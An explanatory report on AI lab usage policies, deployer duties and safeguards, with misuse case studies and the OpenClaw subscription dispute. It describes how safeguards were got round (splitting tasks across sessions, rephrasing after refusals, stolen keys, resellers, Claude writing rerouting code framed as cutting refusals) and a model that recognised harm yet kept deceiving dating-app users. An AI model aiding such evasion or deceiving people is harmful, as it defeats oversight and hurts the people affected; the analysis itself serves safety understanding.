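# How much AI lab safety depends on deployers obeying the terms of service

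## What are usage policies, and whom do they bind?

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, lists the purposes for which an AI company's customers may not use its models and the conditions they must meet when a permitted use is risky. It is part of the terms of service, the contract between the company and its customer. The companies discussed here are labs, which train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. They include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some of their customers are individuals. Others are deployers, meaning businesses or developers that build their own products on a lab's model. The people who use those products are end users. Someone who types a question into an insurer's website may be talking to Claude without having an Anthropic account or knowing that Anthropic is involved.

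Besides writing rules, labs train models to refuse some requests, and they run software that blocks others. But the deployer decides what the product is for, who may use it and whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. A lab's rules on those matters protect people only if the deployer follows them.

### Four channels of access

The route a request takes to the model determines who has agreed to which terms. Anthropic's published contracts cover four routes: its own app, the API, a cloud provider and an authorised reseller.

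An individual who uses the lab's own app has a contract with the lab. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Free plan and to Pro and Max, which are flat-rate subscriptions for one person. The same terms apply when a subscriber runs Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, through one of these plans. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) requires subscribers to be adults and forbids them to share their login, make the account available to anyone else, or resell the service. They also may not use bots or scripts unless they use an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. There is no deployer in this arrangement, so the person who agreed to the terms is also the user. Companies that buy a Team or Enterprise plan are instead bound by the commercial terms, and must tell their staff that the usage policy applies to them.

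The API is the metered channel through which software, rather than a person in an app, sends requests to a model. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. This is the ordinary deployer's channel, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* expressly allow customers to power products for their own end users with it. In return the deployer accepts several duties:

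- It and its end users may use the service only in compliance with the usage policy.
- It is responsible for all activity under its account.
- It must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the service.
- It may not resell the service unless Anthropic approves.
- If a third party sues Anthropic over an end user's violation, the deployer must defend the case and cover the judgment.

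Anthropic says its usage policy applies to end users, but they don't sign its commercial terms, which are an agreement between Anthropic and the deployer. Any agreement end users have made is usually with the deployer. Anthropic therefore enforces the policy on end users through the deployer's account. If it reasonably believes that any end user is breaking the policy, it may suspend some or all of the deployer's access. This gives the deployer a reason to make its users comply, but the compliance clause specifies only the result the deployer must achieve and doesn't require it to screen end users or monitor what they do. Anthropic's earlier terms for Claude on Google's cloud, from March 2024, were a little more explicit about effort. They required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their end users comply (Anthropic, 2024).

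Cloud providers are the third channel. Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, and Google through Vertex AI. The customer pays the cloud company but must follow both its policies and Anthropic's terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says more generally that an outside seller's own licence may apply on top of Amazon's terms. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that the technology behind Bedrock and Vertex AI gives Anthropic no access to what customers send or receive, except when they use models it designates as "Covered Models". For those models, the customer agrees that Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs and review them for safety. For its other models on these services, Anthropic cannot read the traffic to check whether customers are following its usage policy.

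An authorised reseller takes the order and the money, but the buyer still has a contract with the lab. Carahsoft, which sells technology to US government bodies, uses a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* in which the agreement is between Anthropic and the buyer and includes the usage policy. The buyer can lose access if it breaks the terms or if Carahsoft fails to pay Anthropic. Two customers can be using the same model under different rules at the same time, because a new usage policy does not bind an existing buyer until the current order ends, unless the buyer purchases more in the meantime or a change in the law requires the update.

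A company needs specific approval to resell Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which covers companies that promote or support Claude, states that joining the programme gives them no right to resell it. A business that resells without approval falls outside all four channels, and its customers may never have agreed to anything with Anthropic.

### What Anthropic forbids and requires

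Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. It names everyone in the four channels, including "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". The announcement, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

The first part of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to all users. They cover weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, unauthorised hacking, sexual exploitation of children, fraud, surveillance, disinformation, sexually explicit content, and sustained and needless cruelty toward the models, among other things. Several of the bans depend on facts that a conversation with the model may not reveal. For example, users may look for security holes in a server only if its owner has authorised the work, and may monitor a person's movements only if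 that person has consented. A section added in 2026 bans fake reviews, fake personas and networks of websites that pose as independent sources. Anthropic had already prohibited such campaigns in different sections, and combined the rules after finding that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms were using Claude to run them.

The second part sets conditions on uses that Anthropic allows but considers high-risk. It applies to recommendations about individuals in 11 areas:

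- legal advice and medical advice
- finance, credit and insurance
- housing and employment
- education and professional credentials
- access to healthcare and to public benefits
- legal status and the outcome of non-criminal cases

In each area the user, often a deployer, must have a qualified person review the recommendation before an individual receives it as advice or anyone acts on it as a decision. The review must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation. A qualified reviewer has the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one. The user must also tell the individual that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name Claude or Anthropic.

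These conditions rule out some products. A chatbot that interprets a patient's test results and recommends a new dose, with no clinician reading the answer first, violates them even if it is accurate. Anthropic exempts general information, such as an explanation of how a drug works, as well as wellness content, internal drafting and help in understanding advice that a qualified person has already given. Certain wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, can go ahead without human review where the law permits. The deployer has to decide which of these categories its product falls into, and an API request looks the same whether or not a clinician reads the reply before the patient does.

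The scope of the conditions has changed more than once. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited them to consumer-facing outputs, excluding business-to-business uses. The 2026 version instead applies them to outputs that give advice or make decisions about a specific individual, so an employer's internal tool for ranking job applicants is now clearly covered. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, noted that automated news content is no longer on the high-risk list. Anthropic has also added conditions for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, such as vehicles, industrial machinery or drug pumps. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment or a separate controller must also limit its speed, force or dose independently of the model.

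Some rules apply whether or not a use is high-risk. Consumer-facing chatbots, and agents that communicate with outside users, must disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. (An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser.) Whoever builds or deploys an agent is responsible for what it does through those tools. Products for minors must follow additional guidelines as well as the law. A child too young for Anthropic's own app may still use Claude through a deployer's product, where the extra protection depends on the deployer applying it.

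Rijo compared the enforcement paragraphs and found that the new version applies when Anthropic suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 version applied when it learned of one. Anthropic may then warn the customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or end access. An automatic block on a request is not by itself evidence of a violation, and customers doing legitimate security or life-sciences work can apply to verification programmes for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with some government customers.

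### The platform-abuse clauses

One of the 15 sections is of another kind. It deals with how people get and keep access, and most of it would apply even to someone using Claude to plan a birthday party. Anthropic forbids users to:

- coordinate malicious activity across several accounts, or create several accounts to avoid detection
- automate the creation of accounts
- get round a ban by using another account, or give access to someone Anthropic has banned
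- use the service, or provide it to others, in breach of the policy on supported countries and regions
- bypass the product's restrictions without permission, for instance by jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that the model produces what it would otherwise refuse
- pay with stolen or fraudulent payment methods, or evade payment
- train another AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, a practice called distillation
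- resell or proxy access by unauthorised means, including through services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions" or misrepresent which product or client is in use

The last item covers a service that takes requests from its own customers and passes them through accounts sold to individuals for personal use. Anthropic then sees an individual subscriber when the user is really a business or many people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, had no clause on resale, proxying or payment, though it already banned multiple accounts, ban evasion and unauthorised training on outputs. The 2025 consumer terms already forbade subscribers to resell the service or share an account, so the substance of the resale rule predates its inclusion in the current policy.

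Safety is only one reason for rules like these. Distillation and resale also cost a lab money, and a subscription that secretly serves many people undercuts the metered API. A breach of this section may therefore be weak evidence that anyone was harmed.

### What a 2024 survey found

Usage policies differ a good deal from lab to lab. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them and OpenAI's named 46. The average was 20 for developers that kept their models closed and 24.5 for those that released them for download. Twenty-six policies banned disinformation or misinformation and 21 banned material harmful to children, but only seven mentioned weapons.

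Counts like these measure how explicit a policy is more than how strict it is. All 30 developers banned illegal content, which covers much that their policies did not list separately. Klyman also pointed out that developers of downloadable models often cannot enforce their rules against individual users, so a longer list of bans may add little to their burden.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted medical, legal and financial advice and banned certain kinds of surveillance. Anthropic and OpenAI also had explicit rules on weapons and on political content such as campaigning, which Google lacked. Anthropic explicitly banned training on its outputs, while the other two banned using their models to build a competing service. This comparison is out of date. Anthropic alone has since issued four new versions of its policy, and has gone from banning campaign and lobbying content outright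 to banning deception and interference with elections.

Enforcement was harder to study. Klyman reported that ten of 14 developers that took part in a transparency index disclosed some high-level detail about how they enforced their policies. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons for their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Enforcement was also difficult for cloud companies because each carried models from several developers with different rules. Klyman found little evidence that companies distributing other firms' models were using existing tools for filtering requests to enforce those firms' policies.

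Klyman expected the policies to restrain corporate users, who worry about legal risk, but to have little effect on how the average individual behaves. This is plausible, and if it is right, a lab can rely on an established company much more than on an anonymous subscriber. However, Klyman did not measure compliance and left collecting enforcement data to future research. Anthropic has since begun publishing threat intelligence reports on misuse it has found, and has used them to revise its rules.

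### Violation and evasion

Anthropic's policy lists forbidden purposes and forbidden ways of getting access together, but they are different problems, and either can occur without the other. For safety purposes, a violation is a forbidden use of the model, however the user got access. Evasion is breaking the terms to get access or to hide who is using the model and for what.

Suppose a letting agency opens an API account in its own name, pays its bills and uses Claude to reject rental applications, without having a qualified person review the rejections or telling applicants that AI was involved. The agency violates the usage policy without evading anything, and Anthropic could know exactly who the customer is and still not know that nobody checks the rejections. If two flatmates share one Pro subscription to correct their essays, they are evading the consumer terms, but a search of their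 conversations for dangerous content would find nothing.

Harmful use and unauthorised access can occur together. For example, Anthropic might ban a marketing firm for producing fake reviews, and the firm might continue through an unauthorised reseller. The use is as harmful as before, but Anthropic now sees the reseller's account instead of the firm's.

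## Which safeguards still work when a deployer breaks the terms?

Some safeguards, called model-side safeguards, need only the lab's cooperation. The lab trains its models to refuse certain requests and runs real-time classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and can block them. Both act on what a request contains, so a customer who signed up under a false name meets the same refusals and filters as an honest one.

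Account safeguards, such as monitoring, warnings, bans, regional blocks and identity checks, work well only if the lab knows who is behind the account. A criminal with a stolen API key looks to the lab like the key's rightful owner. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the attack traffic with the owners' own. The case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

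Deployers are responsible for the remaining safeguards, which include age limits, human review of high-risk advice, telling people that they are talking to an AI, and keeping a product to its permitted purpose. A lab can require all of these in a contract but cannot carry them out. If a letting agency has nobody checking its automated rejections, no one at Anthropic will check them instead.

### How far model-side safeguards reach

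Refusal training works best against openly harmful requests. An Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker split the work into small tasks across several sessions. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing dissent. The user then tried different prompts and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring.

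Refusals also depend partly on the deployer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's own app, where the system prompt (the standing instructions a product's operator gives the model) contains safety instructions. A deployer on the API writes its own system prompt and can leave such instructions out. The model was also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, which is a weakness when a user falsely claims that a server's owner has approved an attack on it.

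Classifiers run separately from the model, so they keep running even if someone persuades the model to help. Anthropic relies on them heavily enough to sell one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

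This protection also hinders honest users, because a filter with no information about the sender must treat a medical student and a would-be poisoner alike. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, which still block some harmless work and trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85% in testing, mostly so that people could ask everyday health and educational questions without interruption.

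Classifiers can work without the deployer's cooperation, but only if the lab turns them on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had disabled blocking and logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with only basic technical training.

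Anthropic later had a model scan every message the contractors had sent. Its staff then read the flagged conversations that could not be attributed to its own teams or to deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, for eleven months the barriers on those platforms were the models' refusals and other companies' hiring checks. Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist.

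### What a request leaves out

Suppose a deployer sends Claude a month of one person's card payments, log-ins and phone locations, and asks for a summary of that person's movements. The deployer may be a bank checking for fraud on an account whose holder agreed to such checks. Anthropic permits this, because its ban on tracking people exempts analysis they have agreed to, including fraud detection and anti-money-laundering screening. But the deployer may instead be a contractor for a security service that is following a journalist. The data, instruction and answer could be the same in both cases. The difference is whether the person consented, which the request doesn't show. Even if the deployer says the person agreed, it may be lying.

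A more accurate classifier would not solve this problem, because the missing information is outside the text. An owner's permission for a security test and a clinician's review of a drug dose are also outside the text.

Harmful projects can also consist of ordinary tasks. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, likely for Russian government and defence customers. He or she asked for help with price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic says each request seemed mundane by itself. But the same person had Claude write briefings that openly described how to get round European trade controls. Someone looking at the whole account could connect these briefings to the routine requests, which is the main advantage of account monitoring over a filter that judges one exchange at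 a time.

Surveillance software raises a similar difficulty. Claude refused explicit requests from two Iranian units to profile people and write propaganda, but its safeguards let through many requests to build the surveillance tools. In Mali, one subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for a state intelligence platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban had no effect on the platform because it ran on local models.

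The duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI can fail in the same way. A China-based studio ran a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated. Anthropic says that the system prompt resembled one for an ordinary role-play or companion product, and that no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money. In a few sampled cases, the model identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character.

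In biology, a user's intent can be unclear even to someone who knows a good deal about them. Two of Anthropic's cases involved researchers who used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, mostly with a stated medical aim. The classifier largely allowed the work, as Anthropic intended, because it is designed to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. New compounds that might become painkillers or poisons fall outside that purpose. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot be the only layer of protection in such fields, because it can't allow the beneficial work while preventing the harmful work.

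### Six harms compared

How much each of the three groups matters depends on the harm. The last column below is a judgement based on what each group can detect or control, not a measurement of how much harm it has prevented.

| Harm | Model-side safeguards | Account safeguards | Deployer duties | Most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Classifiers block high-risk work on known dangers | Vetting decides who gets looser filters | Little role | Model-side |
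| Cyberattack | Refusals and classifiers block openly dangerous work, most strictly on Fable | Monitoring connects tasks that look ordinary separately | Confirm that the system's owner agreed | Model-side on Fable, shared with account safeguards on other models |
| Surveillance | Refusals stop some open requests to profile people | Investigators link the work to an agency or contractor | Get consent from the people tracked | Account |
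| Unsafe products for children | Refusals stop some harmful content | The lab can ban a maker once it learns of a problem | Age limits and child-specific protections | Deployer |
| Unreviewed medical advice | Little role, since the same answer is allowed after review | Little role unless someone reports the product | A qualified person reviews the advice | Deployer |
| Distillation | Classifiers detect attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Monitoring finds linked accounts | No role, since the customer is the violator | Account |

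Deployer duties matter most for children's products and medical advice, and little for biological weapons, where one failure could be catastrophic. A failure in a children's product or in medical advice usually does less harm, but a business can cause one through neglect, without hiding anything from the lab. The maker of an AI toy, for example, knows that its users are children, while the lab may receive only their questions.

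Surveillance doesn't fit this pattern of severity. The Malian platform covered every mobile operator in the country, but none of Anthropic's strongest filters targets that kind of software. Anthropic relied mainly on detecting the customer, which it did after much of the engineering was finished.

### What Anthropic relies on for its most dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 Anthropic set out a non-binding plan for protecting models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had four layers:

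- access controls, which adjust the safeguards to the setting and the expected users
- real-time classifiers on both requests and answers
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model could scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one
- detection of new jailbreaks, with a rapid response to each

The layers of safeguards did not include account bans or customers' promises to follow the usage policy. The planned responses to a new jailbreak were to patch the weakness, change the model's instructions, retrain the classifiers and send difficult cases to human reviewers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) later argued that the safeguards in place met the company's standard for these weapons.

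Anthropic has rewritten the policy since then, but its decisions about new models still rely on filters. In the September system card, it concluded that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 to the public, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

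Account enforcement has a supporting role. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists five measures against known biological weapons: classifiers, control over who is exempt from them, rewards for people who report flaws, threat intelligence, and security for the model's weights. The threat intelligence team investigates and bans accounts. It also passes on what it learns to help Anthropic improve its filters, so a ban can be useful even if the banned person comes back.

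A ban in the terms of service restrains only the companies that obey it, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for backing one such ban with a safeguard. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building other advanced language models. Anthropic wrote in the first version of the system card that using Claude to develop competing models already violated its terms, but that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

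Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its model from competitors, so this was not purely a safety measure. It was unpopular because in some cases the model would have become less helpful without notice to the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, says Anthropic changed this within 48 hours, so users now see a switch to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Anthropic loosens its filters for users approved by its verification programmes, so a vetted laboratory that breaks its promises would meet fewer automatic barriers than an anonymous member of the public. Once an AI lab loosens its filters in this way, knowing its customers matters much more. After the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic wrote that such programmes were the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. It expects them to need evidence about a user's account and institution, and enough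 stored data to identify misuse.

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reported that one of these models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for roughly two weeks without biological classifiers that could block anything. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. It now relies partly on commitments from outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that it has asked each of them to commit to a set of best practices.

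### Testing the sorting against reported misuse

If model-side safeguards are what mainly stops determined violators, misuse should be rarer on the models with the strongest safeguards. Anthropic's September report appears to fit this prediction. It covers seven areas of harm, from hacking to fraud, and the misuse involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model.

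This evidence is weaker than it looks. Mythos was available only to selected users, so few people had the chance to misuse it. Fable was new, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, less than three months before the end of the nine-month period that the misuse report covers. Fable's availability was also interrupted, since Anthropic later announced that it had redeployed the model.

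At launch, Fable's extra classifiers covered biology, cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI models, but not influence campaigns, surveillance or dating fraud. Anthropic reported no Fable cases in those last three areas either, which is another reason for caution. The extra classifiers can't explain that absence, and Fable's late release probably explains much of it.

The report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. If someone used Fable for a harmful purpose through an ordinary-looking account and never triggered a filter, Anthropic may not know. The company also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and it doesn't say how many people tried to misuse each class of model, so the report can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse for Fable or any other model. However, attempts to misuse Fable may be easier to notice in the fields its filters cover,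 because a classifier can help expose a violator as well as block one. One of the biological investigations began when a classifier stopped a request.

Cases in which Anthropic could see why a user chose a particular model are more informative. Zhipu, a Chinese lab known abroad as Z.ai, wanted to use a stronger model's work to improve its own model's hacking skills. Its researchers turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles and first targeted Fable's cyber capabilities. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu gave up on it and moved to another US lab's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, which it used mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

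Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Zhipu had already got past the account controls when the classifiers stopped it. This is good evidence that a model-side safeguard can work against a customer who ignores the terms. It also shows that strengthening the safeguards on one model may move the misuse to another, including an older model from the same lab.

Moving to another model does less damage if that model is much less capable. In May 2026, before Fable's release, Anthropic found a researcher in an unsupported region who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The researcher reached Claude through rented servers in the United States and exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. Because classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the company's weakest class. Anthropic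 estimated that the help was mostly clerical and far below what a more capable model could have given. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but it is consistent with the company's tests of those models.

Another user, a customer of an unauthorised reseller, got much more help from a stronger model. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The plan was to remove a gene and check that the virus became weaker, in order to learn how these viruses evade the immune system. Because the work focused on weakening the virus, the classifiers did not block it, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account belonged to the reseller, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so Anthropic could learn little from it about who was asking.

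The investigation that began with a blocked request concerned the chikungunya virus, which causes severe fever and pain. Someone had asked Claude to help write a grant application for research at a military research institute that would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier blocked every exchange associated with these requests. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

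Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Claude is not available. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator also rerouted biology questions to more permissive models from other companies and added a test that failed if a question Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude also continued to edit the project's research papers, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

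## What happens when a consumer subscription runs someone else's product?

Anthropic bans routing other people's requests through consumer subscriptions, a practice that exists mainly because it is cheap. A subscription costs the same each month however much of its allowance the subscriber uses, while the API charges for every token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anyone who needs a lot of output therefore has a reason to get it through a subscription, even if they have nothing to hide.

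### What a flat fee buys

In December 2026 Claude's individual plans cost $20 a month for Pro, $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra, according to IntuitionLabs (2025), which has since updated its price guide. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* puts Max at five times Pro's usage in every five-hour period and every week. Ultra allows ten times Pro's weekly usage. Anthropic gives these limits as multiples, not token counts, and how quickly someone reaches them depends on the model and conversation length.

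Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session in which Claude Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. At $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the session costs $0.20 plus $0.30, or $0.50. The $100 monthly Max fee would therefore pay for 200 such hours on the API. Someone who codes for 40 hours a week would use about 173 hours a month, which would cost roughly $87 on the API, so they would save nothing by subscribing.

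An agent can also work at night and run several sessions at once. One session running nonstop for a 30-day month would take 720 hours and cost $360 at API prices. Five at a time would cost $1,800, or 18 times the $100 Max fee. The plan's weekly limit might stop the agent well before that, so a Max subscriber may not get that much work for the fee.

Public estimates of the gap between subscription and API prices vary widely. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) described subscription usage as ten times cheaper. A marketer quoted in *Anthropic Just Closed the Subscription Loophole* (2026) said one agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 of API access in a day. The blog that quoted him or her called this a dramatic way of putting it.

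The incentive to run outside software through a subscription has shrunk since 7 October 2026, when Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans. Max subscribers get $100 and Ultra subscribers get $200, the same as their subscription fees. They spend the credits through an API key, so the commercial terms apply. Someone whose outside software can run on the credits alone has little financial reason to run it through the subscription itself. A heavier user still does, but only up to the plan's limits, because subscribers pay standard API rates beyond them, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

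### How a login lets other software in

When a subscriber signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's server issues a login token, a string that the program attaches to its requests in place of a password. The server treats any software that presents this token as acting for the subscriber, so another program that obtains it can send requests and use up the subscriber's allowance. According to VentureBeat, some outside tools also identified themselves to the server as Anthropic's own software.

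These programs are harnesses, which run a model as an agent by giving it tools and repeated turns. Many people use a harness only for their own work, but the lab loses more when a developer uses a subscription to serve other people.

Suppose a small company sells a tutoring app for children and sends every question through its founder's Max plan. Anthropic sees one adult subscriber, though hundreds of children may be using the account. It doesn't know the app exists, so it can't ask whether the company follows the guidelines for products that serve minors.

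The founder has also accepted the wrong contract, Anthropic's consumer terms instead of its commercial terms. The consumer terms make a subscriber responsible for all activity under the account and for Anthropic's losses from any product built with the service. But they don't impose the duties that deployers have under the commercial terms, such as cooperating with identity checks.

Model-side safeguards still apply to the requests. Anthropic can also read the tutoring company's traffic, which it could not do for most Claude models if the company had properly bought access through Amazon Bedrock.

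Anthropic's current rules for Claude Code bar developers from offering a Claude login inside their own applications, sending users' requests through consumer plans, or collecting and storing subscribers' login details. But a platform may host Claude Code for its customers if it leaves the program unmodified and each customer signs in and pays under their own agreement. These arrangements can look alike to the person using the product.

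| Arrangement | Who has a contract with Anthropic | Whom Anthropic can identify | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subscriber runs an outside harness for personal work | The subscriber | The subscriber, but not always the harness | Depends on how the harness connects and who bills for it |
| A platform hosts unmodified Claude Code and each user signs in | The platform and each user | Each user | Yes |
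| A product sends many users' requests through one subscription | The subscriber | Only the subscriber | No |
| A product uses its own API key | The deployer | The deployer, but usually not its end users | Yes |

### The OpenClaw dispute

The case in the table's first row led to a public dispute in 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that can work for its user around the clock. Peter Steinberger started it as a hobby project and later joined OpenAI, as heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions* reports. Many of its users ran it on Claude subscriptions.

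Anthropic began blocking such tools on 9 January. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that subscribers could no longer connect through OpenCode, an open-source alternative to Claude Code, or through Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said that unauthorised harnesses caused faults and patterns of use that the company could not properly diagnose. VentureBeat added that users often blamed the model when the harness was at fault.

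In February Anthropic changed its documentation to say that subscribers could not use their login tokens "in any other product, tool, or service". After an outcry, it said that nothing was changing, according to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex. That claim had some basis, because the consumer terms already banned most automated access without an API key. But Anthropic had rarely enforced the ban, and developers had built tools that depended on its leniency. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* records that in March Anthropic sent legal demands to OpenCode, whose maintainers then removed the Claude login.

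The main cut-off came on 4 April. Anthropic told subscribers in an email, which firloop posted on the forum Hacker News in *Tell HN*, that their plans would no longer cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could still use these tools with an API key, or with the same Claude login if they turned on "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go option billed separately. Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance, and refunds for people who wanted to leave. Steinberger said that he and a colleague had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but had only delayed it by a week.

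In May, Anthropic partly reversed course and announced that paid plans would again support outside tools, but through a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* found that many subscribers saw the credit as a new restriction and threatened to switch to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The credit never took effect. On 15 June Anthropic announced that it had started, then suspended it about two hours later, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). In Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, the company says that for now outside apps still draw on subscribers' ordinary limits. (The Agent SDK is Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.)

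That notice seems to contradict a warning that one user saw in July in another harness, Pi. According to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), the warning said that Anthropic billed outside harnesses per token instead of counting their use against plan limits. The user found that Anthropic did bill this way. The most likely explanation is that the June notice covers apps built on the Agent SDK, while Pi used the Claude login directly. If so, two subscribers doing the same work with different harnesses could get very different bills.

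### Google and OpenAI

Google also acted against subscribers who used OpenClaw. Garry's List, which opposes both companies' restrictions, says Google followed Anthropic within days. In *Account Suspended (403 ToS) due to OpenClaw usage*, a subscriber named Kang described losing access to two of Google's programming tools, Antigravity and Gemini CLI. Kang had thought Google allowed OpenClaw because it showed a "Sign in with Google" option. Kang was not a heavy user, and had removed OpenClaw and promised to use an API key in future.

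Kang's post shows that someone can break an access rule without meaning to evade anything. It is only one person's appeal, though, and doesn't show how many people Google suspended or whether they got their access back. Google's response was harsher than Anthropic's in April, because OpenClaw users with a Claude plan kept their subscriptions and lost only one way of using them.

OpenAI instead welcomed outside tools. In January it worked with OpenCode on a version that ran on paid ChatGPT plans, and around February it made similar arrangements with the coding tools OpenHands and RooCode. In May, after Anthropic announced its separate credit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of free Codex use. Axios described OpenAI as taking the opposite approach "at least for now", and expected every lab to move away from unlimited use eventually because agents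 consume so much computing power. OpenAI's and Google's positions may have changed since then.

### Shared and resold logins

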